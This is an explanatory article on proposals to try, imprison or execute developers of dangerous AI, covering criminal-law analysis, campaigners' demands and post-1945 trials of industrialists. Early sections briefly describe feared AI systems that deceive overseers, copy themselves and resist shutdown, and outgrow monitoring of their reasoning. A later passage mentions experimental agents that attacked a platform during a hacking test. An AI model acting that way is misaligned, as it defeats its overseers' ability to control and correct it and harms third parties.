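# Nuremberg-style trials and the death penalty for developers of dangerous AI: the treason analogy and the objections to it

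## What would a Nuremberg-style trial of AI developers be?

A Nuremberg-style trial of AI developers would be a criminal trial of individuals for building dangerous artificial intelligence, or for directing or funding the work. The name comes from the German city where, in 1945 and 1946, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union tried surviving leaders of Nazi Germany and rejected the argument that only the German state could be held responsible for their acts. Nobody has held such a trial over AI. Some campaigners and commentators who invoke Nuremberg want a tribunal after a catastrophe, while others want prison for anyone who builds certain systems. Some call the developers traitors to humanity, a label that brings execution to mind because many countries have executed traitors. No known bill would make developing AI punishable by death.

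### The feared disaster

The argument is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building it, uses a slightly less demanding definition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

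Several companies are trying to get there, and some of the people in charge are frightened. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Engineers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and this produces a system whose overall behaviour they cannot fully describe. Alignment means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Engineers can reward good conduct in the situations they think of, but the hard part is getting it to carry over to new situations, and a more capable AI meets more of them. OpenAI's main check is to read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but Pachocki reported that the company can rely on this less and less.

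Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little human help, would make matters worse. Many safety experts fear that alignment would not keep pace and that the systems would become too capable for humans to control (Fortune, 2026). Such a system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People could also deliberately use powerful AI to cause harm, for example by designing biological weapons.

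On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and added that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements and called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found the field, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. Lists of such figures often include 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but he gave that number for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. All of these figures are personal judgments, and Axios noted that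 inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Sceptics dispute the claim on two grounds. Some doubt that superintelligence can be built. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine, that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough, and that self-improvement is an old trope that lets people skip the technical details. Others doubt that even a very capable AI could kill every human. The AI researcher Gary Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knows of no realistic scenario for human extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon chief technology officer referred to in that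 headline, called the alarm a "doom loop". A scientist at the research organisation RAND had earlier argued, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, that extinction would not be so easy to bring about.

Some critics also suspect that the warnings are a sales tactic, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Coxon told Axios about leaving two months before the equity would have vested, which doesn't fit that motive well. Newport's point about feasibility also looks like the weaker half of the sceptical case, because Pachocki, who sees internal results that Newport does not, strongly expects that the present pace could continue into self-improvement. Marcus's doubt is harder to dismiss, because the public warnings contain little detail about how an AI that nobody controls would kill billions of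 people.

### The developer who believes in a 10% chance

A criminal court would have to consider whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires, which lawyers call mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have borrowed from, ranks these states of mind in four levels.

One hypothetical case can illustrate all four. The head of an AI company believes there is a 10% chance that the next system will kill most of humanity, hopes it won't, and orders the staff to build it. The right-hand column below gives the grade of homicide if people did die, according to the sections of the Code reproduced in Open Casebook, an online collection of law course books.

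| State of mind | Test for a result such as death | The developer in the example | Grade of homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent ("purposely") | Causing it is the person's "conscious object" | No, unless the developer wants the deaths | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is "practically certain" | No | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Probably, unless the risk was justifiable | Manslaughter, or murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference" to human life |
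| Negligence | The person "should be aware" of such a risk | Better suited to a colleague who never noticed the risk | Negligent homicide |

Intent does not depend on the odds of success. A sniper who takes a shot with one chance in ten of hitting still means to kill, and a developer who wanted machines to replace humanity would have intent whether the chance of that was 10% or 1%. The developer in the example does not want this. Knowledge requires practical certainty, and a 10% risk is far below that. Combining the risks from several companies does not establish knowledge either. If ten companies each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, which is dreadful but still not practically certain.

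So the lawyers would argue over whether the developer was reckless. The developer plainly knows of the risk, and the risk seems substantial. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and, as Axios pointed out, almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But the risk must also be unjustifiable, and *Crime and Culpability*, a 2009 work of legal theory, argues that these two requirements are not independent. The defence could use this argument, because the size of risk that counts as too much may depend on the reason for running it. A surgeon may accept a 10% chance of killing a patient who would certainly die without the operation, while a driver who accepts a 1% chance of killing a child to save a minute is reckless.

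The developer's reason is most likely the race between AI companies. The AI researcher Stuart Russell believes that the head of every main AI company would like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would replace its head (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). The developer might also argue that people need the models for defence. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for protection against other AI, though Pachocki warned in the same essay against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness".

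The Code has a similar general defence, called the choice of evils, for a person who believes that an otherwise criminal act is necessary to avoid a greater harm. For any crime that recklessness is enough to establish, the defence fails if the defendant was reckless in bringing about the dilemma or in judging what it required. A developer who helped to start the race would struggle to meet that condition. The developer also lacks the consent that the surgeon has from the patient. However, the Code's test for recklessness requires a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding person in the defendant's situation, and a defence lawyer would point out that the rival companies were all doing the same.

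Negligence covers people who failed to see what they should have seen. An executive who never considered the danger might be negligent, while one who had studied the question and sincerely agreed with Newport might be guilty of nothing. Awkwardly, this makes a developer who takes the warnings seriously, and admits it, more culpable than one who laughs at them. Everyday speech blurs the difference between recklessness and negligence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test, and Newport described the company's conduct first as "reckless" and then as "negligent". In court, the choice between those words would depend on whether the staff had foreseen the danger.

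A public estimate like Hubinger's is not a confession, because it concerns AI in general over ten years and Hubinger's own job is to make the technology safer. A prosecutor would need to show what a particular defendant believed about a particular system, and that the defendant went ahead anyway. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had supplied no emails, no project that someone could shut down, and no occasion on which leaders saw the technology slipping beyond their control and ignored the signs. Forlini was asking for material that regulators could act on, and a criminal court would need at least as much.

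### What the charge might be

A crime against humanity is an international crime, such as murder or extermination, that someone commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Harming humanity is not enough. A developer who takes a risk that goes wrong may kill more people than any army has, but it would still be open to argument whether there was an "attack".

Treason is the crime of betraying a state to which one owes loyalty as a citizen or resident. In the United States, only levying war against the country or aiding its enemies counts as treason. Humanity is not a state, so being a "traitor to humanity" is not currently a crime.

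Endangerment offences, such as drunk driving, come closest to what the developer in the example has done, because they punish creating a danger even if no harm follows. They matter here because the law of attempt may not cover a developer who builds the system if everybody lives. Under the provisions in Open Casebook, attempted murder generally requires the purpose of killing or the belief that one's act will kill, and this developer thinks that it probably will not. In New York, a person commits a felony by recklessly creating a grave risk of death "under circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life", according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, and the maximum sentence is seven years. Pennsylvania treats reckless endangerment as a misdemeanor, according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*.

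The sceptics' arguments would help the defence here. The New York offence requires that a grave risk actually existed. If Newport is right that these companies cannot build a superintelligence, the developer never created a risk of extinction, whatever the developer believed. Pennsylvania's wording is broader, since it covers conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger.

### Three demands that people run together

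In a trial after a disaster, the prosecutor must prove that people died and that the defendant's acts caused their deaths, under a law that already made those acts a crime. If the worst fears about AI come true, no judges will be left, so the demand for such a trial makes sense only for a catastrophe that enough of society survives to convene a court.

A criminal ban in advance would forbid the work itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The 30-word statement, printed in full in O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, specifies no offence, court or penalty. Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand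 for adequate safety measures. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban on superintelligence in the United States.

Breaking a prohibition is a crime only if legislators attach a punishment to it. If they did, the prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knowingly built a forbidden system. The court would not have to decide whether 10% was too much, because the legislature would already have settled that.

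A legislature could make death the penalty for breaking a ban, for a crime that courts try after a disaster, for both or for neither. Neither Coxon nor the organisers of the 2025 statement called for the death penalty. The Nuremberg judges sentenced some defendants to death and others to prison, and acquitted a few, so a person can want a trial on that model without wanting executions.

Anyone who wants death sentences must also argue that prison would be too little, because a fair conviction establishes only that the developer did a serious wrong with a guilty mind. The Code keeps these questions separate. It makes murder a felony of the first degree and puts the death sentence in square brackets, as an option for each state, with a separate section to govern it. It also classes ordinary reckless killing as manslaughter, so the developer in the example could face a death sentence only if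 the prosecutor showed extreme indifference to human life.

To justify execution as a deterrent, its supporters would have to show that it stops people whom the threat of life in prison does not. Prison would also keep developers away from the computers. And a court can release a prisoner if the scientific case against that person collapses, which is important while experts disagree about whether the danger exists.

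Supporters of execution can answer that recklessly killing hundreds of millions of people is worse than any single deliberate murder. Proportionality requires a punishment to fit both the gravity of the wrong and the guilt of the offender, so this answer has some force after a disaster, but much less when a developer has broken a ban and nobody has died.

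## Who has called for such trials, and what did they ask for?

No named writer appears to have called in public for the execution of AI developers. Anonymous people online may have done so, but without specifying a charge or a court, or making an argument. Holly Elmore invokes Nuremberg and predicts trials and prison. Geoffrey Miller wants everyone else to shun developers, whom he calls traitors.

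Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want companies that break their proposed ban on superintelligence to face "the corporate death penalty", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The phrase refers to the government dissolving the company, not executing anyone. The individuals in charge could go to prison for up to twenty years, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders calls for global ban on AI superintelligence*.

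### Elmore and the "Berkeley trials"

Elmore is the executive director of PauseAI US, a nonprofit that wants an international treaty to pause work on the most advanced AI until it can go ahead safely. In *Holly's basilisk* (2026), Elmore asks what would happen to AI developers after a disaster that most people survived. Campaigners call such a disaster a "warning shot", and many hope the earliest disasters will be bad enough to convince everyone but small enough to live through. Elmore finds it ghastly to hope for deaths and thinks it is too dangerous for humanity to wait for them. In Elmore's scenario, the world agrees to a pause after such a disaster. A 10% chance of extinction suddenly feels real to the public, who turn on the people who ran the risk. Elmore suggests calling what follows "the Berkeley trials", after the Californian city where many people in AI safety live.

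Elmore bases her case against the companies on their own conduct. She says they constantly warn that advanced AI will be dangerous but build it anyway, ask for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, and keep weakening their safety commitments. In doing so, she says, they have been "writing their own prosecution from the beginning". Lobbying and abandoning a voluntary promise are not crimes, though a court might treat them as evidence of what the developers were thinking. Elmore expects the defendants to argue that they broke no existing law and that a rival would have built the system anyway, and she compares both defenses to arguments from the Nuremberg trials.

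Elmore also cites a strike that hit a school in Minab on February 28, 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran. She puts the dead at 156, including 120 children, and writes that Anthropic was involved in "one of the worst war crimes against civilians since the Vietnam War". She argues that after a warning shot, people would see the strike as part of a pattern of reckless endangerment.

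The public evidence supports much less than that. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In press reports, US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

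In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore said that Claude had selected the school as a target, but also that the public may never learn exactly what happened. If the public can't know what happened, she can't be sure that Claude selected the school. Even proof of Claude's role would be odd evidence at the Berkeley trials. A company whose software helps an army bomb the wrong building may have done something terrible, but that is a different wrong from risking humanity's survival, and a court would probably judge it under the law of war.

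Liron Shapira, a podcast host and PauseAI US member, pressed Elmore on how far she would go. When he described how the Allies had executed Nazi leaders, she replied, "I'm not advocating that." She wants an international court that would consider everyone the developers had harmed, and she rejects vigilante justice. She thinks it would be just to imprison people for knowingly imposing a risk they openly admit to. But she could also imagine sparing them prison if they cooperated, for example by helping to work out what had happened or making sure the threat was gone. She told Shapira that this was "certainly not a full proposal".

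Shapira asked whether everyone who worked at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, before any ban, should go to prison under a new retroactive law. Elmore would not commit to a policy. Shapira would rather convince legislators to pass a law and then punish only the people who break it. Elmore pointed out that people can go to jail for violating health codes, which are trivial compared with a risk to millions of lives. But those codes exist before anyone violates them, so her comparison supports passing a law now, as Shapira prefers, and gives little support to trials under a retroactive law.

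The post's title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help to build it sooner. Elmore had noticed that some people in AI fear being left out of the elite if superintelligence arrives, but that nobody fears what would happen to them if the world paused. So she reversed the threat and warned AI workers to be afraid of the humans who survive: "you're going to be tried and you're probably going to jail". She told Shapira that she wrote the post mainly for the people who would be on trial, hoping they would quit, and that she cares about punishment only as far as it helps prevent the disaster.

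That makes the Berkeley trials more a warning to employees than a plan for a court. The warning is weaker because an engineer who expects to go free in exchange for cooperating has less to fear. One reader who replied to the post would be even more lenient with companies that pause in time, and expects their leaders to be "lauded as heroes". The same reader promised to demand an international tribunal if the companies did not pause and a serious but survivable catastrophe followed.

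### Miller and the word "traitor"

Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, gave a speech in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff members. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) gives the full text. He argued that superintelligence would probably exterminate humanity, and would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if it didn't. He wanted strict regulation and treaties to shut down its development worldwide, and a global campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build" it. He wanted people to regard the developers as apostates, a danger to children, and "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation".

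Miller did not ask for anyone to be charged with treason, and no American court can try anyone for apostasy. He compared superintelligent systems to migrants crossing an unguarded digital border, an "invasion by alien intelligences" that would take people's jobs and never assimilate. In that comparison, developers are the people who let the migrants in. When readers complained that the speech was partisan, he explained that he chooses arguments to suit each audience's values, and that with liberals he might talk about inequality instead. He appears to have chosen "traitor to our nation" for the same reason, while "betrayer of our species" is closer to what he believes about everyone in the industry, whatever their nationality.

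In online comments from the same period, Miller explained why he thinks denunciation is necessary. He argued that regulation is too slow, and that campaigners cannot take away the developers' salaries but can take away the prestige of the job. He also thinks that people who warn of extinction but stay friends with the builders look as if they don't believe their own warnings. He argued that a parent whose children are in danger denounces the person responsible. He holds responsible the people who lead the AI industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it or defend it on social media.

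Miller once wrote that these people should be "punished" as well as ostracised, but he didn't name a punishment, and elsewhere he wrote that he was "not calling for violence". The process he described in detail was social. Developers would go through intense shame, months of despair and the worst ostracism of their lives. He said campaigners should then offer them "a path towards redemption", in which they would blow the whistle on their former employers, tell the public what they had seen and join the fight against superintelligence.

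The replies were mixed, even among people who fear AI as much as Miller does. One reader wanted to call the work evil without calling the people who do it evil, because a person who hears "you are evil" stops listening and cannot change sides gradually. Another objected to stigmatising everyone "associated with" the technology when only some people are responsible for it. Miller largely agreed and exempted people who make narrow products such as self-driving cars.

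Another reader replied that the companies' leaders should take the blame. This reader observed that even with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, it had been hard to punish the scientists who did the research, and that leaders make easier targets because they have less moral standing than rank-and-file researchers. Lady Constance Lytton, who campaigned for women's right to vote in Britain, had described policemen and even prison guards as very good people and blamed their leaders. The reader also worried about timing, because where most people are already vegetarian, social pressure may deter the few who eat meat, but a small minority that calls everyone else evil mostly damages itself. Miller answered that surveys found a majority already worried about AI, so campaigners only need to show people how many others agree with them.

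An OpenAI employee who works on alignment joined one of these discussions after someone had brought up Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The employee had lost much of an extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent, and wrote that it gave no reason to engage with the people making it. This is only one person, with an obvious interest in rejecting the accusation, but also the sort of person Miller needs as a whistleblower. Miller could fairly reply that a decade of friendly conversation had not slowed the companies down. Still, if a plan depends on insiders coming forward, blaming their bosses is more likely to help than blaming the insiders themselves.

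### Demands for ordinary prosecutions

In the weeks after Coxon's warning, several commentators wanted AI executives held personally accountable, but by more ordinary means than Nuremberg-style trials. Kayyem (2026), a former US homeland security official, wrote that the tools already exist to punish "those who threaten our right to stay alive". The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) suggested that executives might take more care if they faced prosecution whenever their systems broke the law. The Resilience opinion piece *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (2026) accused them of endangering other people's lives and property for money. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argued for personal legal consequences on top of penalties for the companies.

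| Who and when | Accused | Alleged wrong | What would trigger it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, September 2025 | Anyone trying to build superintelligence | Betraying the species and the nation | Nothing further; it should start now | Stigma and ostracism, then a way back |
| Elmore, 2026 | Those responsible at AI companies | Knowingly endangering humanity | A disaster that humanity survives, followed by a pause | Probably prison, perhaps waived for cooperation |
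| Common Dreams, September 23, 2026 | Executives of the top AI companies | Creating a system that breaks the law | A cyberattack or other unlawful act by the system | Criminal prosecution |
| Resilience, September 29, 2026 | AI executives | Endangering others for profit | "If they mess up" | "A very high price" |
| Tsetis, October 17, 2026 | AI executives | Knowingly putting the public at risk | The risk itself | Personal legal consequences |
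| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Companies and the individuals in charge | Trying to build superintelligence | A breach of the proposed ban | Dissolution; up to twenty years in prison |

The comparison with drunk driving suits a developer who has taken a dangerous risk but not yet caused harm. But Resilience loses this advantage by proposing to penalize executives only "if they mess up".

### The same demand in other causes

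Campaigners invoked Nuremberg long before anyone applied it to AI. On September 19, 2006, David Roberts, a staff writer at the environmental magazine Grist, read an extract from George Monbiot's book *Heat* about how some of the people who had long denied that tobacco was harmful were now denying global warming. Roberts wrote in Grist's *The denial industry* that once the world was scrambling to limit the damage, "we should have war crimes trials for these bastards", and called it "some sort of climate Nuremberg". Like Elmore, he pictured a frightened public looking back for culprits, but his were the think tanks and commentators who spread doubt rather than the people who ran the oil companies.

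The phrase spread quickly. On October 6, Spiked's *Global warming* (2006) objected that calls of this kind treated sceptics as people to silence or criminalise, and extended the logic to hanging them like the men at Nuremberg, though Roberts had not mentioned hanging. Staff of the Senate environment committee, which a prominent climate sceptic chaired, then attacked him publicly. At first he was defiant, writing "Sue me for rhetorical excess" in Grist's *Attacked by Inhofe finally* and insisting that the deniers were criminals morally if not legally.

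He changed his mind within about a month of the original post, as the legal blog post *Roberts Reconsiders Nuremberg Analogy* noted at the time. In Grist's *The possibly final word on Nuremberg*, he explained that comparing opponents to Nazis is a bad idea, and that the Nuremberg trials had ended in executions, which he opposes in all cases and certainly for lying. He had also realised that he wasn't much interested in punishment. He wanted the liars to admit what they had done and to suffer "simple social opprobrium". He decided that a better model was South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which after the end of apartheid could grant amnesty to people who fully confessed to political crimes.

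Elmore and Miller have ended up surprisingly close. She is willing to give up prison sentences in exchange for help in finding out what happened, and he offers whistleblowers redemption. Both proposals resemble the South African commission more than Nuremberg. People seem to invoke Nuremberg for its moral force, then find its procedure less useful once they work out what they want from the accused. The name also leads others to bring up hanging, as Spiked did in criticizing people like Roberts, and as Shapira did with Elmore, who had written only about jail.

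On June 23, 2008, the climate scientist James Hansen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the heads of fossil energy companies "know what they are doing" and should stand trial "for high crimes against humanity and nature" (*Last Chance to Divert Disaster*, 2008). He accused them of deceit, telling the Guardian that it was criminal for such a person to put out misinformation that even affected school textbooks, according to JURIST's *Oil execs should be charged with crimes against humanity* (2008). He named no statute, court or penalty, and he told the committee that convictions would be "no consolation" if climate change ran out of control. The rest of his testimony was about the climate and remedies such as a carbon tax and a halt to new coal plants.

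Writing for a campaign group, Rowell took up the call in *Its time to put the oil barons on trial*, but no international court has tried an oil executive for deceiving the public about the climate. American cities and states have instead sued oil companies in civil courts. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who expects a Nuremberg for AI developers, although the charge against them would be different. Hansen accused oil executives of hiding a danger, whereas several heads of AI companies have publicly announced the danger of their own work, which makes it harder to accuse them of deceit. The free-speech objection is also weaker for AI developers, because building a machine is not expressing an opinion. But the objection applies fully to Miller's longer list, which includes people who merely defend the industry on social media.

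In October 2012, Richard Parncutt, a professor at the University of Graz in Austria who studies the psychology of music, proposed online that "the death penalty is appropriate for influential GW [global warming] deniers". He did not want the death penalty for Anders Breivik, who had murdered 77 people in Norway the year before, but argued that warming was different because it would very probably cause hundreds of millions of deaths.

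The accounts of what Parncutt wrote and what followed come from hostile writers. Newby (2014) quoted the proposal in an article about activists who wanted to silence sceptics. Parncutt had taken the text down by December 27, once people started reading it, according to *2012 Green Weenie of the Year* (2012), a post about a mocking award from a conservative blog. He later apologised "to all those who were offended" and rewrote the text, according to The New American, a right-wing magazine.

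Someone could make the same argument about a developer who accepts a 10% risk of extinction, because the expected deaths are on the same scale. It would be stronger in one respect, because the developer would be creating the danger, while a climate sceptic only helps to delay the response to one. But Parncutt relied on deaths he thought highly probable. Anyone who wanted to execute the developer before a disaster would have to defend killing a person over deaths that, by the developer's own estimate, will probably never happen.

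During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of vaccines and lockdowns demanded a "Nuremberg 2.0" for scientists, officials and doctors. They appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules on consent to medical experiments that American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors, and argued that mass vaccination was an experiment on people who had not freely agreed to it. The German lawyer Reiner Fuellmich promised a second Nuremberg, and in 2022 he helped stage online hearings before a "grand jury" that had no legal power. At a rally in London in July 2021, Kate Shemirani, a nurse whom the British regulator had struck off, told the crowd that doctors and nurses had been hanged after the original trials. Politicians condemned the speech, and many health workers heard it as a threat.

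These accusers were wrong about the facts. Regulators had authorised the vaccines after large clinical trials, and the vaccines went on to save millions of lives. Yet the accusers were completely convinced, and like Elmore they described a reckless elite, a deceived public and a reckoning to come. An accusation can sound grave and still be false, so a court would have to settle the science before deciding whether anyone was guilty.

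The COVID-19 pandemic is also weak evidence against Elmore's prediction that a disaster would rally the world behind prosecutions. It killed millions of people, and no international tribunal has tried anyone for it. But nobody has established how the virus first reached humans, and most people did not think health officials had caused the pandemic. After an AI disaster, the public might know within days which company had built the system.

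## What did the trials after 1945 decide about industrialists and scientists?

In August 1945, the Allies set the rules for the main Nuremberg trial in the *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945). It gave the judges power to try people for three kinds of crime. Crimes against peace meant planning, starting or waging a war of aggression. War crimes were breaches of the laws of war, such as killing prisoners or deporting civilians to slave labour. Crimes against humanity were murder, extermination, enslavement and similar acts against civilians, along with persecution connected to one of the other crimes.

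The Charter also ruled out several excuses. Individuals were responsible for these crimes, and high office was neither a defence nor a reason for a lighter sentence. Orders from a superior were no defence either, though the judges could reduce a sentence because of them. Crimes against humanity were punishable even if local law allowed them. That rule would weaken one defence Elmore expects from AI developers, that they broke no existing law. Critics have always disputed, however, whether the Allies could fairly apply it to acts already committed. The judges could sentence anyone they convicted to death or to any other punishment they considered just.

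The Allies indicted 24 men. One killed himself before the trial and another, the arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp, was too ill to be tried. The judges acquitted three of the other 22. They sentenced twelve to death, three to life in prison and four to terms of ten to twenty years.

Albert Speer, who ran German arms production from 1942, was sentenced to twenty years in prison. The judges cleared him of crimes against peace because he took the job after the wars had begun, and because making weapons helped the war effort in much the same way as other industries did. They convicted him over slave labour because he had demanded workers knowing that many would be foreigners forced to come. Fritz Sauckel, who rounded up those workers, was hanged. The judges gave Speer some credit for resisting Hitler's orders to destroy German industry at the end of the war.

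The tribunal acquitted Hjalmar Schacht, the banker who had financed German rearmament. The judges held that rearming a country was not a crime in itself, and that the prosecutors had to show Schacht did it as part of a plan for aggressive war. This ruling favours people who build dangerous things, and it is about as close as the main trial came to deciding whether building them is a crime.

The Charter also let the judges declare an entire organisation criminal, so that later courts could punish people for having belonged to it. The judges did this to the SS, the force that ran the concentration camps, but exempted members who had neither known of its crimes nor taken part in them. So even for the SS, they did not approve the blanket punishment that Shapira asked Elmore about for the staff of AI companies.

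### The men who sold the gas

Four other trials are closer to the case of an AI developer. A British military court held the first in Hamburg, and American judges held the other three at Nuremberg. The results below come from two official reports, *The Zyklon B Case* and *The Krupp Trial*; the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6*; and legal scholar Aurey's *The Nuremberg Doctors' Trial* (2017).

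| Trial | Accused | Convicted | Sentences | Main crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B, 1946 | 3 | 2 | Death for both | Supplying gas for mass murder |
| Doctors, 1946–47 | 23 | 16 | Death for seven; at least ten years in prison for the others | Experiments on prisoners; killing patients |
| IG Farben, 1947–48 | 23 | 13 | 18 months to eight years | Slave labour; plunder |
| Krupp, 1947–48 | 12 | 11 | Nearly three years to twelve years | Slave labour; plunder |

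Zyklon B was a pesticide that armies and camps used to kill the lice that spread typhus. The SS also used it to murder most of the roughly 1.1 million people who died at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch owned the Hamburg firm that sold it east of the Elbe. The British charged Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and the firm's senior technician Joachim Drosihn with supplying the gas "well knowing" that it would be used to exterminate prisoners.

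Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses could not be a war crime. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that to convict, they had to be sure that Zyklon B had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was being used to kill people. Under this test, the product's legitimate uses were no defense for a seller who knew about the murders.

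The evidence against Tesch was fairly direct. A former bookkeeper, Emil Sehm, testified that he had found a report Tesch dictated after a business trip in 1942. According to the report, army leaders had complained that burying the growing number of Jews they shot was unhygienic. Tesch had suggested gassing people in a closed space, as his firm did with vermin, and had offered to train SS men in the method. Sehm copied the details but burnt his note the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer testified that Tesch had told her about the gassing of human beings and had seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied all of it.

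Nobody could produce a conversation or document showing that Weinbacher knew, so the prosecutor relied on Weinbacher's position in the firm. Tesch travelled for up to 200 days a year, and Weinbacher ran the firm while he was away, with access to the travel reports and accounts. By early 1944 the firm was arranging deliveries of nearly two tons of gas a month to Auschwitz, and Weinbacher earned a commission on profits. The judge advocate said in his summing-up that the prosecution's case rested on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". The court convicted Weinbacher anyway, and the British hanged him along with Tesch.

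Drosihn had visited several camps and said he had once told Tesch that he saw things there contrary to human dignity. But Drosihn had no part in sales. The judge advocate advised that his knowledge could not make him guilty if he could neither influence nor stop the deliveries, and the court acquitted him.

After the verdict, Tesch's lawyer pleaded that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had refused to cooperate. The plea failed, and Tesch was executed. The argument that a rival would build superintelligence anyway is very similar. A company that kept selling an AI model to a customer it knew was planning a massacre would be in much the same position as Tesch. But a developer who sees a 10% chance of disaster has no such customer and does not know that anyone will die.

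### IG Farben and the limits of inference

IG Farben was a chemical company with about 188,000 staff by 1942. American prosecutors charged its managers with helping to prepare and wage aggressive war, conspiring to do so, plundering factories in occupied countries and using slave labour. They also charged three of the managers with belonging to the SS.

The judges acquitted every defendant of the charges about aggressive war. In US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), they explained that Hitler had revealed his plans at secret meetings that none of the defendants attended, while assuring the public that he wanted peace. The managers had helped Germany rearm, but the prosecutors had not proved that they knew what the weapons were for.

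The judges also worried about extending guilt too far. They described the managers as "followers and not leaders", and reasoned that if supporting an aggressive war were enough for guilt, a court could convict a farmer who grew extra food for the army, or a housewife who saved fat for munitions. This reasoning would not help the head of an AI company much, because the head decides what the company builds and may have told the public how dangerous it is. It would help an investor, a chip supplier or a junior engineer more.

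Farben chose a site near Auschwitz for a new synthetic rubber plant partly because the camp could supply slave labour, and its managers planned from the start to use it. Prisoners who became too weak to work were sent to the gas chambers. The company gave prisoners hot soup at noon and some extra clothing, and the judges accepted that it had not set out to be cruel. They still convicted the three managers most closely involved, because those men had sought the labour knowing how the SS abused the prisoners.

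The managers replied that the state had set their production quotas and forced them to take these workers. The judges believed that a manager who openly refused would have suffered drastic retaliation, and they accepted this defence of necessity for most of the accused. They rejected it for anyone who had shown initiative or gone further than the state required. The tribunal convicted five men of crimes involving slave labour. Lindner, a historian of the company, notes that those who built the Auschwitz plant received the heaviest sentences. Paul Hebert, one of the three judges, dissented because he thought more of the managers shared the blame.

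Farben also owned 42.5% of Degesch, another company in the Zyklon B trade, and three of the defendants sat on Degesch's board. The judges acquitted them of the charges relating to the gas. The board rarely met and had little influence over management, and the judges held that even a person who knew about large shipments to the camps need not have guessed their purpose, because crowded camps needed insecticide. Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, testified that in 1943 an SS officer had told him about the killings and threatened him with death if he repeated it, and that he had kept the secret from the defendants.

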